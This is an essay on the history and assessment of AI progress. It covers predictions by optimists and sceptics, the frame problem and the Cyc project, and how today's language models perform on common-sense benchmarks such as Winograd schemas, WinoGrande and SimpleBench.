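Another mistake, which Michie had already noticed, is to assume that what is easy for people will be easy for machines. In 2016 the deep-learning researcher Andrew Ng wrote that if a typical person can do a mental task in under a second, AI could probably automate it now or soon. Recognizing that a friend is upset takes less than a second, but it depends on a lot of unconscious processing. AI's later results in mathematics strongly support Mitchell on this point. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, while robots still struggle with housework. But Mitchell also listed carrying on a conversation among the hardest things for machines, and language models now do that routinely. Her point also counts against some sceptics, because if the things people find hard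 are often easy for computers, nobody should have been very confident that advanced mathematics would stay beyond them for long.

Mitchell takes her third fallacy, *wishful mnemonics*, from a 1976 paper by Drew McDermott, who later coined the term "AI winter". A mnemonic here is a name that a programmer gives to part of a program. McDermott complained that researchers would call a routine UNDERSTAND and then believe that it understood. He suggested calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it understood. The names of benchmarks can also mislead people. When programs beat people on a question-answering test, the press announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading, although the programs could often find the answers through statistical shortcuts. A current example is ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games on which Astra did so well.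 Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, points out that success on it does not prove AGI, despite the name. Later progress cannot really count against this warning, because it is about how to read evidence and does not predict what machines will do.

The last fallacy Mitchell describes is the belief that intelligence is all in the brain. She quotes Geoffrey Hinton's remark that understanding documents at a human level would probably take trillions of connections. The largest networks then had only billions, but he was sure the hardware people would fix that. Much larger networks, with no bodies, can now summarize contracts and answer questions about them, which supports Hinton on documents. But this does little to test Mitchell's wider argument that emotion, bodily experience and common sense are so closely connected in people that we may not be able to build one without the others.

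Mitchell also predicted in 2021 that the cycle of AI springs and winters would probably continue. No winter had come by late 2026. The current boom began in about 2012 and has lasted roughly twice as long as the one in the 1980s.

### How well the sceptics did

AI skeptics also made predictions, and some failed badly. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that computers could not translate properly because translation takes intuition, which he said computers cannot have. Muehlhauser found little argument for this last claim in Taube's book. Computers now translate between most major languages, whether or not they use intuition to do it.

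Dreyfus did much better. In 1965 he wrote a report for the RAND Corporation comparing AI research to alchemy. He predicted that optimism about AI would fade, and described a pattern of early success, grand claims, unexpected difficulty and disappointment. He also saw that computers would have trouble with ambiguous language and with context. Muehlhauser thought the report was largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons, though he had expected a poor argument from a philosopher of Dreyfus's school.

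But Dreyfus pushed his conclusions too far. *AI prediction case study 2* cites his suggestion that "the boundary may be near" for computers, and his advice to think in the long run about machines that are not digital. The programs that have since beaten the world's best players at chess and Go all run on digital computers. According to Muehlhauser, Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a digital computer when he meant that it was impossible with the programming methods of the time. Only this practical claim has held up, not the claim that digital computers were limited in principle.

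In 1967 Dreyfus lost a game of chess to Mac Hack, a program from MIT. AI researchers enjoyed his defeat because his report had mocked an earlier program for losing to a ten-year-old. Dreyfus answered that he had only described how badly computers played in 1965 and had never said that no computer would beat him. The loss shows little, because he was a weak player. Deep Blue's victory over the world champion in 1997 is a better test of his views on chess. He had argued that good players notice the few moves that matter, while programs count through vast numbers of them, and he doubted that counting could get very far. He was right about how people play, but he underestimated how well a program could play by counting.

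Professional forecasters have also underestimated AI. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, arranged a forecasting contest with cash prizes for accuracy. The forecasters expected the best model in June 2022 to solve about 13% of a set of competition mathematics problems, but it solved 50%.

Other forecasters have overestimated progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) had seen fairly strong arguments that by August 2025 models might succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person eight hours, but they had not reached that level. The length of task that models could handle was doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 210 days historically. Progress was therefore about half again as fast as before, but still slower than he had thought possible.

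AI's record is harder to judge because people tend to stop calling a task intelligent once a machine can do it, which researchers call the AI effect. After Deep Blue won, for example, people came to see chess as mere calculation. As a result, people keep counting AI's failures but stop counting its successes. The change of mind is sometimes justified, since Deep Blue showed that a machine can play superb chess without being able to do anything else. It is less justified when someone names a test in advance as proof of intelligence and finds fault with it only after a machine has passed.

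### How much should past failures count?

The following calculation is only an illustration of how to combine past failures with newer evidence. Suppose we count machine translation, the general AI research of 1956 to 1973, and the expert systems of the 1980s as three failed waves of optimism. We want to estimate the chance that the next wave leads to human-level AI.

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next attempt will succeed when all we know is how the earlier ones went. After *s* successes in *n* attempts, the chance is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). With no successes in three attempts, this is 1/5, or odds of 1 to 4.

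Suppose the new wave produces a machine that can talk sensibly about almost any subject. Say that 80% of real waves would produce one by this stage, and 20% of failing waves would. This evidence is four times as likely if the wave is real, so by Bayes's rule we multiply the odds that it is real by four. The odds rise from 1:4 to 4:4, which is a chance of 1 in 2.

Both inputs are open to argument, and the answer changes a lot with them:

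| Failures counted | No new evidence | Evidence 2 times likelier if real | 4 times likelier | 20 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 50% | 67% | 91% |
| 3 | 20% | 33% | 50% | 83% |
| 15 | 6% | 11% | 20% | 56% |

We might reasonably count only one failed wave, since Muehlhauser thinks the boom of the 1980s was mainly about useful narrow systems, and the translation researchers were not trying to build a general machine either. We might instead count the fifteen failed predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's collection. If we count the seventy years from 1956 to 2025 without human-level AI, the same rule gives a chance of about 22% that it arrives in the next twenty years.

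The rule also makes assumptions that don't fit the case very well. Before the first attempt it gives a 1 in 2 chance of success, which is high for a machine that nobody knew how to build. It then treats each wave as another try with the same unknown chance of success, even though each had faster computers than the last and researchers had learned from earlier failures.

Most of the disagreement is about how strong the new evidence is. A sceptic can say that every wave of AI had impressive demonstrations, so another one is perhaps twice as likely in a wave that will reach human-level AI as in one that will fail. An optimist can reply that the makers of the 1954 translation program picked its sentences, while the public can type anything into a language model. That seems to me a fair reason to put the ratio well above two, but nobody has a set of successful waves from which to measure it. Multiplying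 together a long list of good test results would exaggerate the ratio, because a model that is good at mathematics is likely to be good at programming too, so the second result adds less evidence than the first.

### What experts and forecasters expect now

The most quoted recent survey comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society. In March 2025, according to Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, 76% of the 475 AI researchers surveyed thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would achieve AGI. They were judging a method, so their answers don't show when they expected AGI. A researcher who expected the missing idea to turn up within a year could have given the same answer as one who thought AGI impossible. The survey also came before GPT-5, and companies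 have since changed how they train their models as well as making them larger, so it is unclear whether today's systems count as the approaches the researchers had in mind.

In recent surveys, researchers have predicted earlier dates for human-level AI. Mitchell cites surveys from 2016 and 2018 in which the median researcher gave it a 50% chance of arriving by a date between 2040 and 2060. In late 2023 Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers, whose combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. A year earlier, the forecast date for the same question was 2060. But when the researchers considered every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same achievement, so a gap of almost seventy years suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

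Individual forecasters have moved their AGI dates both earlier and later in 2026. In January, about eight months before the release of GPT-6 Astra, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, changed his median date from 2027 to 2034. According to Voss, Kokotajlo did so because real-world progress had been slower than he expected and because scaling has practical limits.

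François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, has instead brought his AGI forecast forward. In 2024, he complained that OpenAI had set back progress to AGI by five to ten years by drawing the industry into language models, as repeated in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026). *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (Pixel Magazine, 2026) reports that he revised his forecast after Astra came out in September 2026, saying that progress had been twice as fast as he had predicted.

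The change deserves some weight because Chollet designed the test and had publicly doubted this approach. With the same software around each model, OpenAI's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in one generation, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. But on a broader index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Astra initially scored the same as the model it replaced. Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, thought Astra looked impressive but expected "loads of problems" with open-ended real-world tasks.

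## Why did writing common sense down as rules fail?

The first serious plan for giving machines common sense was to write it down. McCarthy listed the sixteen premises of his airport problem for a program he called the *advice taker*, which he planned to build with Marvin Minsky. People would improve it by telling it facts in a logical language, and they would need to know almost nothing about how it worked. The learning programs of the time were much more limited. Arthur Samuel's checkers program could adjust the weight it gave to features of a position, but it could not discover a new strategic idea. McCarthy reasoned that a program could hardly learn such an idea by itself if nobody could explain it to the program.

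The advice taker had a simple reasoning routine that took a list of premises and wrote down whatever followed from them in one step. McCarthy expected the program's intelligence, "if any", to lie in the procedures that chose the premises, since reasoning from everything it knew would take too long. He proposed storing its knowledge in something like files. Given the goal of being at the airport, the program would look for a file on that goal, then for one on getting to places in general, which would hold the rules about walking and driving, and then for one on wanting things. McCarthy left the details to a later paper, and Bar-Hillel called the idea half-baked.

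### The frame problem

Even simple plans were hard to reason about in logic. In 1969 McCarthy and the computer scientist Patrick Hayes tried to prove that a person who looks up a friend's number and dials it will end up talking to the friend. They could not finish the proof, because they had no premise that the caller would still have the telephone after looking up the number. They could add that premise, but they would need similar ones for every action in every other plan. The frame problem, as they called it, is how to state what an action leaves unchanged without writing endless rules.

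The problem comes from the way their logic handles time. Each fact holds in a particular *situation*, meaning the state of the world at one moment. Each action leads to a new situation, where the program has to establish every fact afresh. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates this with an object that someone paints and then moves. Suppose someone paints a red chair blue and then carries it from the house into the garden. Under one rule, a thing has a certain colour after someone paints it that colour, so the chair is blue after the painting. Under another, a thing is in a certain place after someone moves it there, so the chair ends up in the garden. But the rules don't determine the chair's colour in the garden, because neither excludes the possibility that carrying a chair changes its colour.

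To conclude that the chair is still blue, the program needs a *frame axiom*, a rule that a thing keeps its colour when someone moves it. It needs another rule that a thing stays where it is when someone paints it. Two such rules are easy to write, but most actions leave most facts unchanged, so a program with *M* actions and *N* changeable facts needs almost *M* × *N* frame axioms.

Suppose a household robot has 100 actions and keeps track of 200 facts, and each action changes two of them. That makes 20,000 action-fact pairs, and the robot needs a rule for each one, even though the action leaves the fact unchanged in 19,800 of them. *Actions*, a set of lecture slides by Brachman and Levesque (2005), puts the number of these no-change rules about twice as high because it counts separate rules for facts that stay true and facts that stay false. One example in the slides is that electing a new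 Prime Minister of Canada does not change an object's colour.

The computer scientist Raymond Reiter found a way to do without nearly all of these rules, which the title of his 1991 paper called "a simple solution (sometimes)". Start with one fact, such as whether a vase is broken, and list everything that can change it. Dropping a fragile vase breaks it, and so does a bomb that goes off next to it. Repairing the vase makes it whole again. Now assume that the list is complete. If the vase was whole before an action and broken afterwards, the action must have been a drop or an explosion, so every other action leaves a whole vase whole. A single rule, called a *successor-state axiom*, can therefore cover all the cases. For any fact *F*, it has this form:

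*F* is true after an action if and only if the action makes *F* true, or *F* was true before and the action does not make *F* false.

So the vase is broken after an action if the action was one of the two that break it, or if it was already broken and the action was not a repair. The rule covers the election in Canada without mentioning it. The robot's 200 facts need 200 rules of this kind, each about as long as the list of actions that affect that fact. The robot also needs 100 rules about when each action is possible, and some statements that the actions are distinct, but it no longer needs the 19,800 frame axioms.

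Short rules can be slow to use. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, points out that successor-state axioms solve the problem of representing what stays the same, but not of inferring it efficiently. To find out whether the vase is still whole after fifty actions, a program may have to apply the same rule fifty times.

The assumption that the list is complete is a more serious limitation. *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus* (Schubert, 1990) presented an earlier method of the same family, described in its subtitle as being for "worlds with fully specified actions". A programmer might specify a warehouse that fully, but in a home, a vase can also break because someone fills it with boiling water or because a cat walks along the shelf.

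### Conclusions that a program can take back

People get by with incomplete lists because they assume things are normal until they learn otherwise. *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (Hanks and McDermott, 1986) gives the example of someone who usually meets their adviser on Thursdays. They cannot prove that next Thursday will be an ordinary one, but they count on the meeting and change their mind if they hear the adviser will be out of town.

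In classical logic, a new premise can add conclusions but never remove one. If the program has concluded that the chair in the garden is blue, it has to keep that conclusion even after it learns that someone dragged the chair through red paint on the way there. The programmer also cannot list all the exceptions beforehand. McCarthy and Hayes tried this with their example of a telephone call. The page might be torn out of the phone book, the caller might be blind, or the friend might suddenly fall ill, and they saw that they could keep adding exceptions indefinitely.

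Logicians therefore developed systems with default rules, which apply unless something contradicts them. In McCarthy's version, a fact stays true after an action unless it is *abnormal* with respect to that action, and the program assumes no abnormalities beyond those its premises require. Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott found that this method gives the wrong answer in a story with only three events, now known as the Yale shooting problem.

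A man, whom later accounts call Fred, is alive. Someone loads a gun, waits for a while, and shoots him. The premises say that loading a gun makes it loaded, and that shooting Fred with a loaded gun kills him. They mention no effects of waiting. Any reader concludes that Fred dies, but two different stories fit the premises:

| | After loading | After waiting | After shooting | What fails to persist |
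|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended story | Gun loaded, Fred alive | Gun loaded, Fred alive | Fred dead | Fred's being alive, when shot |
| Unwanted story | Gun loaded, Fred alive | Gun empty, Fred alive | Fred alive | The gun's being loaded, during the wait |

In the unwanted story, the gun mysteriously unloads itself. That is an abnormality, but it saves Fred, which removes the abnormality of his death. Each story therefore has exactly one abnormality, and the program has no basis for selecting the intended one. It can conclude only that Fred is either alive or dead.

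Hanks and McDermott traced the mistake to the direction of the reasoning. Someone who starts at the beginning and assumes at each step that nothing odd happens gets the intended story, while someone who starts by assuming that Fred survives has to work back to an empty gun. One proposed remedy was to prefer stories in which the abnormalities come as late as possible. Hanks and McDermott accepted that this worked for their example. But if several years passed before the shot, it would be reasonable to think the gun was no longer loaded. They complained that logicians had to know the sensible answer first and then look for a formula that produced it.

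The technical problem turned out to be easier than this suggested. Lifschitz's *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* centres on a default rule for persistence that Reiter published in 1980. The shooting example made the rule look hopeless, although Hanks and McDermott had not tested it. Researchers later combined it with one-way rules for the effects of actions. A program with such rules can infer from a loaded gun that Fred will die, but it cannot infer from Fred being alive that the gun was empty, so the unwanted story is ruled out. By 2001 a program built on Reiter's default could check whether the Space Shuttle could still manoeuvre in space with several parts of its control system broken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the technical frame problem "more-or-less solved".

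### Deciding what matters

None of this solved the relevance problem, which Bar-Hillel had raised in 1958. Engineers could list the switches and wires in the Shuttle's complicated control system, but there is no comparable list of what a robot in a kitchen might need to consider.

Suppose a robot takes a teacup out of a cupboard. It has to update its record of where the cup is, but it can ignore the temperature of the room and the position of the teapot. If there was a spoon in the cup, it has to update the spoon's position too. A robot with a small database could check every entry, but one that knew as much as an adult could not do so every time it moved its arm. Most symbolic programs use what McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy, which is to change the entries that the action obviously affects and leave the rest unchanged, so the robot's records would probably still place the spoon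 in the cupboard.

What matters also depends on the robot's task. The robot can now fill the cup, which matters if it is making tea, and the shelf where the cup stood is now clear, which matters if it is cleaning the cupboard.

Faster searching does not remove the difficulty. In a fraction of a second, a search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but somebody has to think of those two words. McCarthy's filing system has the same weakness. The file on getting to places would hold the rules about cars, and a careful programmer would add rules about keys and fuel. The file would probably not mention the small child asleep upstairs, and nothing would direct the program to the file on children.

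The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". McDermott replied that people often stop too soon as well, as chess beginners do when they overlook consequences on the board. This is a good answer to anyone who expects a machine to consider everything, but Fodor objected that it does not tell the programmer where the machine should stop. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, considers the philosophers' worries only superficially related to the technical problem they are named after. He has a point, and it helps explain why logicians could solve the technical problem without making robots much better at noticing things like spoons.

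### Micro-worlds, frames and scripts

Around 1970, researchers at MIT put off the relevance problem by writing programs for very small artificial domains, which they called micro-worlds. The most famous program, Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, obeyed commands in a limited range of English about a simulated world of blocks. Choosing what was relevant was easy because that world contained so little. The researchers hoped to make micro-worlds gradually more realistic and then combine them until they covered everyday life.

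In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), Dreyfus and Dreyfus argued that common sense could not be built by combining micro-worlds, which are models of small, isolated domains. Physicists can study a simple system on its own and add complications later, because the same laws hold in the larger system. But the worlds of business and the theatre make sense only to people who already share ordinary human concerns, so they are not self-contained parts from which someone could assemble everyday life. A program about shops joined to a program about families would still not explain why a boy hides the receipt for his mother's birthday present. The brothers did not prove their claim that there is *no way* to combine micro-worlds, but nobody managed it.

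In 1973 Minsky proposed a different way to organize everyday knowledge. A *frame* is a data structure that describes a typical situation, such as a child's birthday party. Its top part holds what is always true. The slots below it hold the details, and most already contain a default. If a story about a party does not mention a cake, the program assumes there was one, and changes the entry if the story later says the guests had ice cream instead. Roger Schank's *scripts* did the same for sequences of events. A restaurant script describes customers ordering, eating, paying and leaving, so when a story mentions only that a man ordered fish and left a large tip, the program can infer that he ate the fish.

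Frames and scripts let a program fill in what people leave unsaid more easily than the advice taker's separate premises did. But the program has to choose the right frame first. Suppose a robot sees balloons, a cake and several children. This is probably a birthday party, but it could also be a bakery celebrating its opening. Price labels on the cakes would settle it, but the robot has to know that they matter here and the colour of the carpet doesn't. If it needs another frame to know that, it has to choose that frame too, and so on. Hubert Dreyfus called this a "regress of contexts".

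The regress must stop somewhere, since people recognize birthday parties without trouble. A symbolic programmer can hope it stops at a small set of basic rules, though nobody has found them. Dreyfus thought it stops at know-how, a skill that people do not hold as facts. His argument is strong against programs that can recognize a context only by consulting an explicit description of a wider one. It is much weaker against a mechanism that responds to the whole scene at once, and it does not show that no computer could run such a mechanism. Winograd found this criticism persuasive. He "lost faith" in AI, according to Dreyfus and Dreyfus, and began teaching the philosopher Martin Heidegger in his computer science course at Stanford.

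### Cyc

Douglas Lenat thought the earlier programs simply knew too little. In 1984 he and Mary Shepherd started Cyc, a project to write down the everyday knowledge that people take for granted. Lenat (1995) recalls in *CYC* that they thought the project would probably fail but saw no alternative.

They saw no alternative because language, learning and knowledge each seemed to depend on the others. In "The box is in the pen", the pen is an enclosure, and in "The pen is in the box" it is something to write with. A program that knows the usual sizes of boxes and pens can tell which meaning is intended. It could learn such facts by reading, but to read it must already understand sentences like these. Lenat planned to have people enter about a million statements by hand, so that from the mid-1990s Cyc would know enough to learn the rest by itself.

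Dozens of people entered the knowledge as statements in a formal language based on logic. They looked for facts too obvious to appear even in children's encyclopedias, such as that nobody can remember events that have not happened yet, or that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table. The team tried to write general rules wherever they could. Cyc covered about a thousand occupations, and Lenat's staff wrote one rule that two occupations are usually separate unless one is a kind of the other. This saved them from writing roughly a million individual rules, such as that doctors are rarely plumbers.

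Most of the statements had exceptions. For example, people can usually see each other's noses, but not in the dark, and they can't usually see each other's hearts, except during heart surgery. The Cyc team at first put all the statements into one large pool. Later they assigned each statement to one or more *contexts* with stated assumptions, such as that the people involved are awake, can see, and have enough light. Cyc treated a statement as true by default within its context, and when there were arguments for and against a conclusion, it compared them.

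By 1995 there were hundreds of these contexts, including ones for weddings, camping trips and supermarkets. Lenat acknowledged that they resembled Schank's scripts. They also did not settle Dreyfus's question, because a program still had to work out which context it was in. As the collection grew, finding the statements relevant to a question became harder. The team gave up the guarantee that Cyc would find every conclusion that followed from its statements, in exchange for speed and a richer language.

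Cyc could do some useful things. A 1995 prototype checked personnel records for violations of common sense, such as employees listed as hired before they were born or as their own emergency contacts. Lenat also described a word processor that would question a sentence about a boy resting his bare toes on a warm wooden *sock*, and suggest *dock*. According to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), the company Lucid was using Cyc with the Cleveland Clinic to help find patients for clinical studies. Doctors would type in a request, and Cyc was to pick out suitable patients and show its reasoning for each choice, an advantage over systems that cannot explain their answers. But the developers had to add new medical knowledge for the job, just as the builders of expert systems did.

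Cyc never began to learn by itself in the way Lenat had planned. In 1995 it contained about a million hand-written statements, which had taken about a hundred person-years to produce. *Cyc*, Liu's critical history of the project, puts the totals after forty years at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. That works out at roughly 10,000 statements per person-year up to 1995 and about 15,000 afterwards (29 million divided by 1,900). The two counts may not cover quite the same things, and some of the later work presumably went into software. Still, if Cyc had been learning from books, the rate should have risen by far more than half.

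Liu concludes that there is still no evidence that Cyc has general intelligence, and partly blames the secrecy and insularity of Lenat's company. Liu adds, in a passage quoted by Tsai (2025) in *Obituary for Cyc*, that Lenat repeatedly predicted a breakthrough that never came. The secrecy also makes Cyc hard to judge, because outsiders had few chances to test it. *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* calls the results unimpressive for such huge resources, and stresses that a machine needs both knowledge and a way to apply it to real problems.

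Lenat's admirers mostly defend the attempt rather than the result. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls Cyc "a magnificent experiment", though he never managed to use it. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, credits Lenat with being the first to try really hard to make symbolic AI work. Marcus has long argued for combining symbolic AI with neural networks, and on that view Cyc had only one of the two necessary parts. Lenat had expected one million statements to be enough for learning to take off, and nothing in the record suggests that Cyc was close to that point with 30 million. This weakens the possible defense that Cyc just needed more statements.

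### From written rules to learned ones

The attempt to write common sense down as rules failed partly because there was so much to write, and partly because people are much worse at stating when a fact matters than at stating the fact itself. Given enough time and money, people can state a good deal of what they know about peanut butter and tables. But a program that works from explicit statements also needs statements about when each fact matters. Adding more facts makes this harder because there are more to choose from.

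A system that learns from examples does not depend on anyone's ability to state these things. Lenat wrote in 1995 that statistics about which words occur together would not settle which kind of pen a sentence means. He was right about the simple statistics of the time, but too pessimistic about statistics in general. Training a language model adjusts its connection strengths until the other words in the passage affect what the model predicts after "pen". Nobody writes a rule about the sizes of boxes, a list of contexts in which it holds, or a frame axiom for each thing that stays the same.

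That does not prove that learned systems have common sense. Some philosophers argue that the relevance problem arises for neural networks too, and a network can overlook the spoon in the cup. But Cyc's failure is not evidence that it will, because Cyc failed at a step that the network's builders skip. Even Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who thought that some thirty years of rule-writing had been a mistake, described neural networks in 1988 as "a live option" again.

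## How well do today's language models do on tests of common sense?

The best language models of late 2026 score about as high as ordinary people on at least one written test of everyday reasoning. In 2016, the top program in a competition based on the best-known test of common sense scored 58%, compared with about 45% for guessing. But the new scores are hard to interpret, because earlier models passed such tests and still made absurd mistakes elsewhere, and even the best current models sometimes answer a simple question correctly on one try and incorrectly on the next.

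### Winograd schemas

The best-known test grew out of Terry Winograd's sentences about the city councilmen and the women who wanted a permit. In 2012 the computer scientists Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern described a test made of similar pairs, the Winograd Schema Challenge. They wanted a replacement for Turing's game, in which a program can get a long way with jokes and evasive answers. This is their standard example:

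- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too *big*.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too *small*.

With "big", "it" means the trophy, and with "small", it means the suitcase. Changing one word reverses the answer, so a program that looks only at the grammar, or always picks the first noun, gets one sentence right and the other wrong. Levesque and his colleagues also tried to avoid pairs that a search engine could solve. "Big" applies to trophies about as well as to suitcases, so counting which words occur together shouldn't help. Adults get the answer because they know that a large thing won't fit inside a smaller one, and the three researchers thought a program would need to know this too.

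Language models came to solve these problems without any special component for reasoning. In 2018 Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le of Google replaced the pronoun with each candidate and had a language model compute which version was more probable. In the trophy example, they would compare a sentence ending "because the trophy is too big" with one ending "because the suitcase is too big". Their models picked the right version 64% of the time. GPT-2 reached 71% in 2019, and GPT-3 reached 88% in 2020, compared with about 92% for people.

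GPT-3 did not have general common sense. In August 2020 Davis and Gary Marcus gave it a story about someone who pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 wrote that the drinker was now dead. In a later review, *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Davis, Morgenstern, Marcus and others accepted that language models had beaten the test, but not that they had solved the problem of common sense.

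The test fell short of its makers' hopes partly because some of the sentences contained clues. In one pair, a tree crashes through the roof of a house, and the owner has to get "it" *removed* in one version and *repaired* in the other. The words "tree" and "removed" often appear together, as do "roof" and "repaired", so a program can use those associations to choose the right noun. But most of the pairs had no such obvious clue. The bigger mistake was to assume that any program that chose the right noun so often would also be sensible in other ways. GPT-3 had learned enough about sizes and containers, in some form, to get the suitcase sentences right, but this didn't help it with fruit juice.

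### Removing the clues

In 2019 Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI tried to remove the clues from a much larger test, WinoGrande. They paid online workers to write tens of thousands of new sentences in pairs, then filtered them automatically. A neural network turned each sentence into a list of numbers, and simple classifiers, each trained on a random part of the collection, predicted the answers from those numbers. The filter removed the sentences the classifiers most often got right and repeated the process on the rest, which left about 12,000 questions. People got 94% of the test questions right, and the best network at the time got 79%. GPT-4 got 87.5% in March 2023.

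This kind of filter removes easy sentences whether they are easy because the writer left a careless clue or because the network had learned the relevant fact about the world. The low scores that followed therefore came partly from choosing questions that networks of that type did poorly on.

Another problem is that published questions end up in the training data. OpenAI found 132 of the 273 Winograd schemas in GPT-3's training text, although the model's score fell by only about three points without the questions the company had flagged. Researchers can also check for memorization by changing the wording. In 2025 Ine Gevers and colleagues at the University of Antwerp paraphrased the WinoGrande questions, and every model they tried did worse on the paraphrases. They found little sign that memorization was the cause, so the models were probably relying on something about the original phrasing.

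### What the scores predict

A test of common sense is more useful if the models that do well on it also do well at other tasks that require common sense. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) checked this with 23 models that anyone can download, from six families including Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. None was among the leading models of 2026, so its results are better evidence about the tests than about the best current AI.

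Each model took WinoGrande and three other widely used benchmarks. In HellaSwag, a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday situation. Social IQA is about people's motives and reactions, and Physical IQA is about how to use objects. The models also did eight other tasks, such as working out what a character wrongly believes, recognizing an indirect request, and detecting sarcasm.

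The benchmark rankings matched the task rankings fairly well on two of these tasks: the one about false beliefs, and TRIP, which is about whether a sequence of physical events makes sense. On the other tasks, the match was weaker or inconsistent. On one measure, models with higher benchmark scores were worse at recognizing what a speaker implies. On average, a model's rank on a benchmark differed from its rank on a task by six places, out of 23 models.

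Some of the agreement may come from general ability, since a large, well-trained model tends to do better at everything. When Gevers and Daelemans allowed for size, family and scores on tests of grammar, mathematics and science, none of the links remained statistically reliable. But 23 models are too few to detect any but the strongest links after so many adjustments. They also used five of the families to predict the scores of the sixth. For the false-belief task, predictions from size and the other test scores were worse than guessing the average, but adding the commonsense scores predicted about 48% of the variation between models. The benchmarks seem to measure something useful, but much less than the name "common sense" suggests.

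Cleaning up the questions did not help much. HellaSwag has about 10,000 questions, many with typing errors or more than one reasonable answer, and a cleaned version keeps only about 1,500. A similar revision of Social IQA keeps 1,300 of 2,000. Both revisions ranked the models in much the same order as the originals, and neither was reliably better at predicting the other tasks. The paraphrased WinoGrande changed the order but was a worse predictor. Its correlation with the false-belief task was only 0.35, compared with 0.88 for the original, where 1 means identical rankings.

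A model may also have a piece of everyday knowledge and fail to use it. *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (Karakaş, 2026) tested this with ambiguous Turkish sentences, such as one that means "The bodyguard of the fashion model who ran away from reporters was very strong." Grammatically, either person could have run away, but fashion models have more reason to. When asked whom the description applied to, the 86 Turkish speakers chose the person in the bodyguard's position 65% of the time when that reading was more plausible and 26% of the time when it was not. None of the three language models showed a clear shift in the same direction. The strongest, a version of Qwen3 from July 2025, chose that person less often when the reading was more plausible (70%) than when it was not (90%).

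The paper's subtitle, "Humans Succeed, Large Language Models Do not", is too broad. Karakaş tested Qwen3 on only ten sentences of each kind, so its two percentages represent nine and seven sentences. The other two models were very small. Karakaş limits the conclusion to the models tested and says they don't include the strongest ones for Turkish. Also, the people answered a direct question, whereas Karakaş inferred the models' readings from the probabilities they gave to two possible continuations.

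Some newer tests require an explanation instead of a choice between answers. *CommonWhy* (Toroghi, Moradi Kalarde and Sanner, 2026) has 15,000 questions about real people, places and events. One asks why An Chang-ok could not have voted for Choi Kyu-hah to become president of South Korea, and an accepted answer is that he became president in 1979 and she was born in 2003. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, gave an acceptable reason about 68% of the time, and GPT-5.1, released that November, between 57% and 60%. There is no human score for comparison. Few people could answer that example without looking up both names, so a wrong answer may show a gap in factual knowledge rather than a lack of common sense.

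### Trick questions

SimpleBench is a set of more than 200 multiple-choice questions meant to be answered better by ordinary people than by the best models. The questions cover space, time and social situations, and many contain a trick. In one of the published examples, Beth puts four ice cubes into a frying pan at the start of the first minute, five at the start of the second, an unstated number at the start of the third, and none in the fourth. She adds an average of five a minute while the pan is frying a crispy egg. The task is to work out how many whole ice cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute.

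The right answer is zero, because ice melts in a hot frying pan. Someone who only did the arithmetic would work out that an average of five cubes a minute over four minutes makes twenty, so Beth must have added eleven in the third minute. Eleven and twenty are both among the options. A model trained on thousands of school problems has learned that the numbers in a question are usually needed for the answer. People who have cooked an egg are more likely to realize that the ice would melt.

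Scores on SimpleBench have risen quickly:

| Who answered | Leaderboard date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | November 2025 | 61.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | November 2025 | 76.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 81.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 83.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | September 2026 | 86.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 86.6% |
| Nine people | Human baseline | 83.7% |

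The June score appears in a newsletter by Doroshenko, and the September scores come from a copy of the leaderboard described in Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026).

The best model's three-point lead over people on this test is best read as a tie. According to Tabbit, the nine people answered 25 questions each, or 225 in all. Even if we treat those answers as independent, the margin of error on the human score is about five percentage points either way. Nine volunteers are also a poor sample of people in general. A tie is still an improvement for the models, because in November 2025 the best one was seven points behind people and GPT-5 Pro was 22 points behind.

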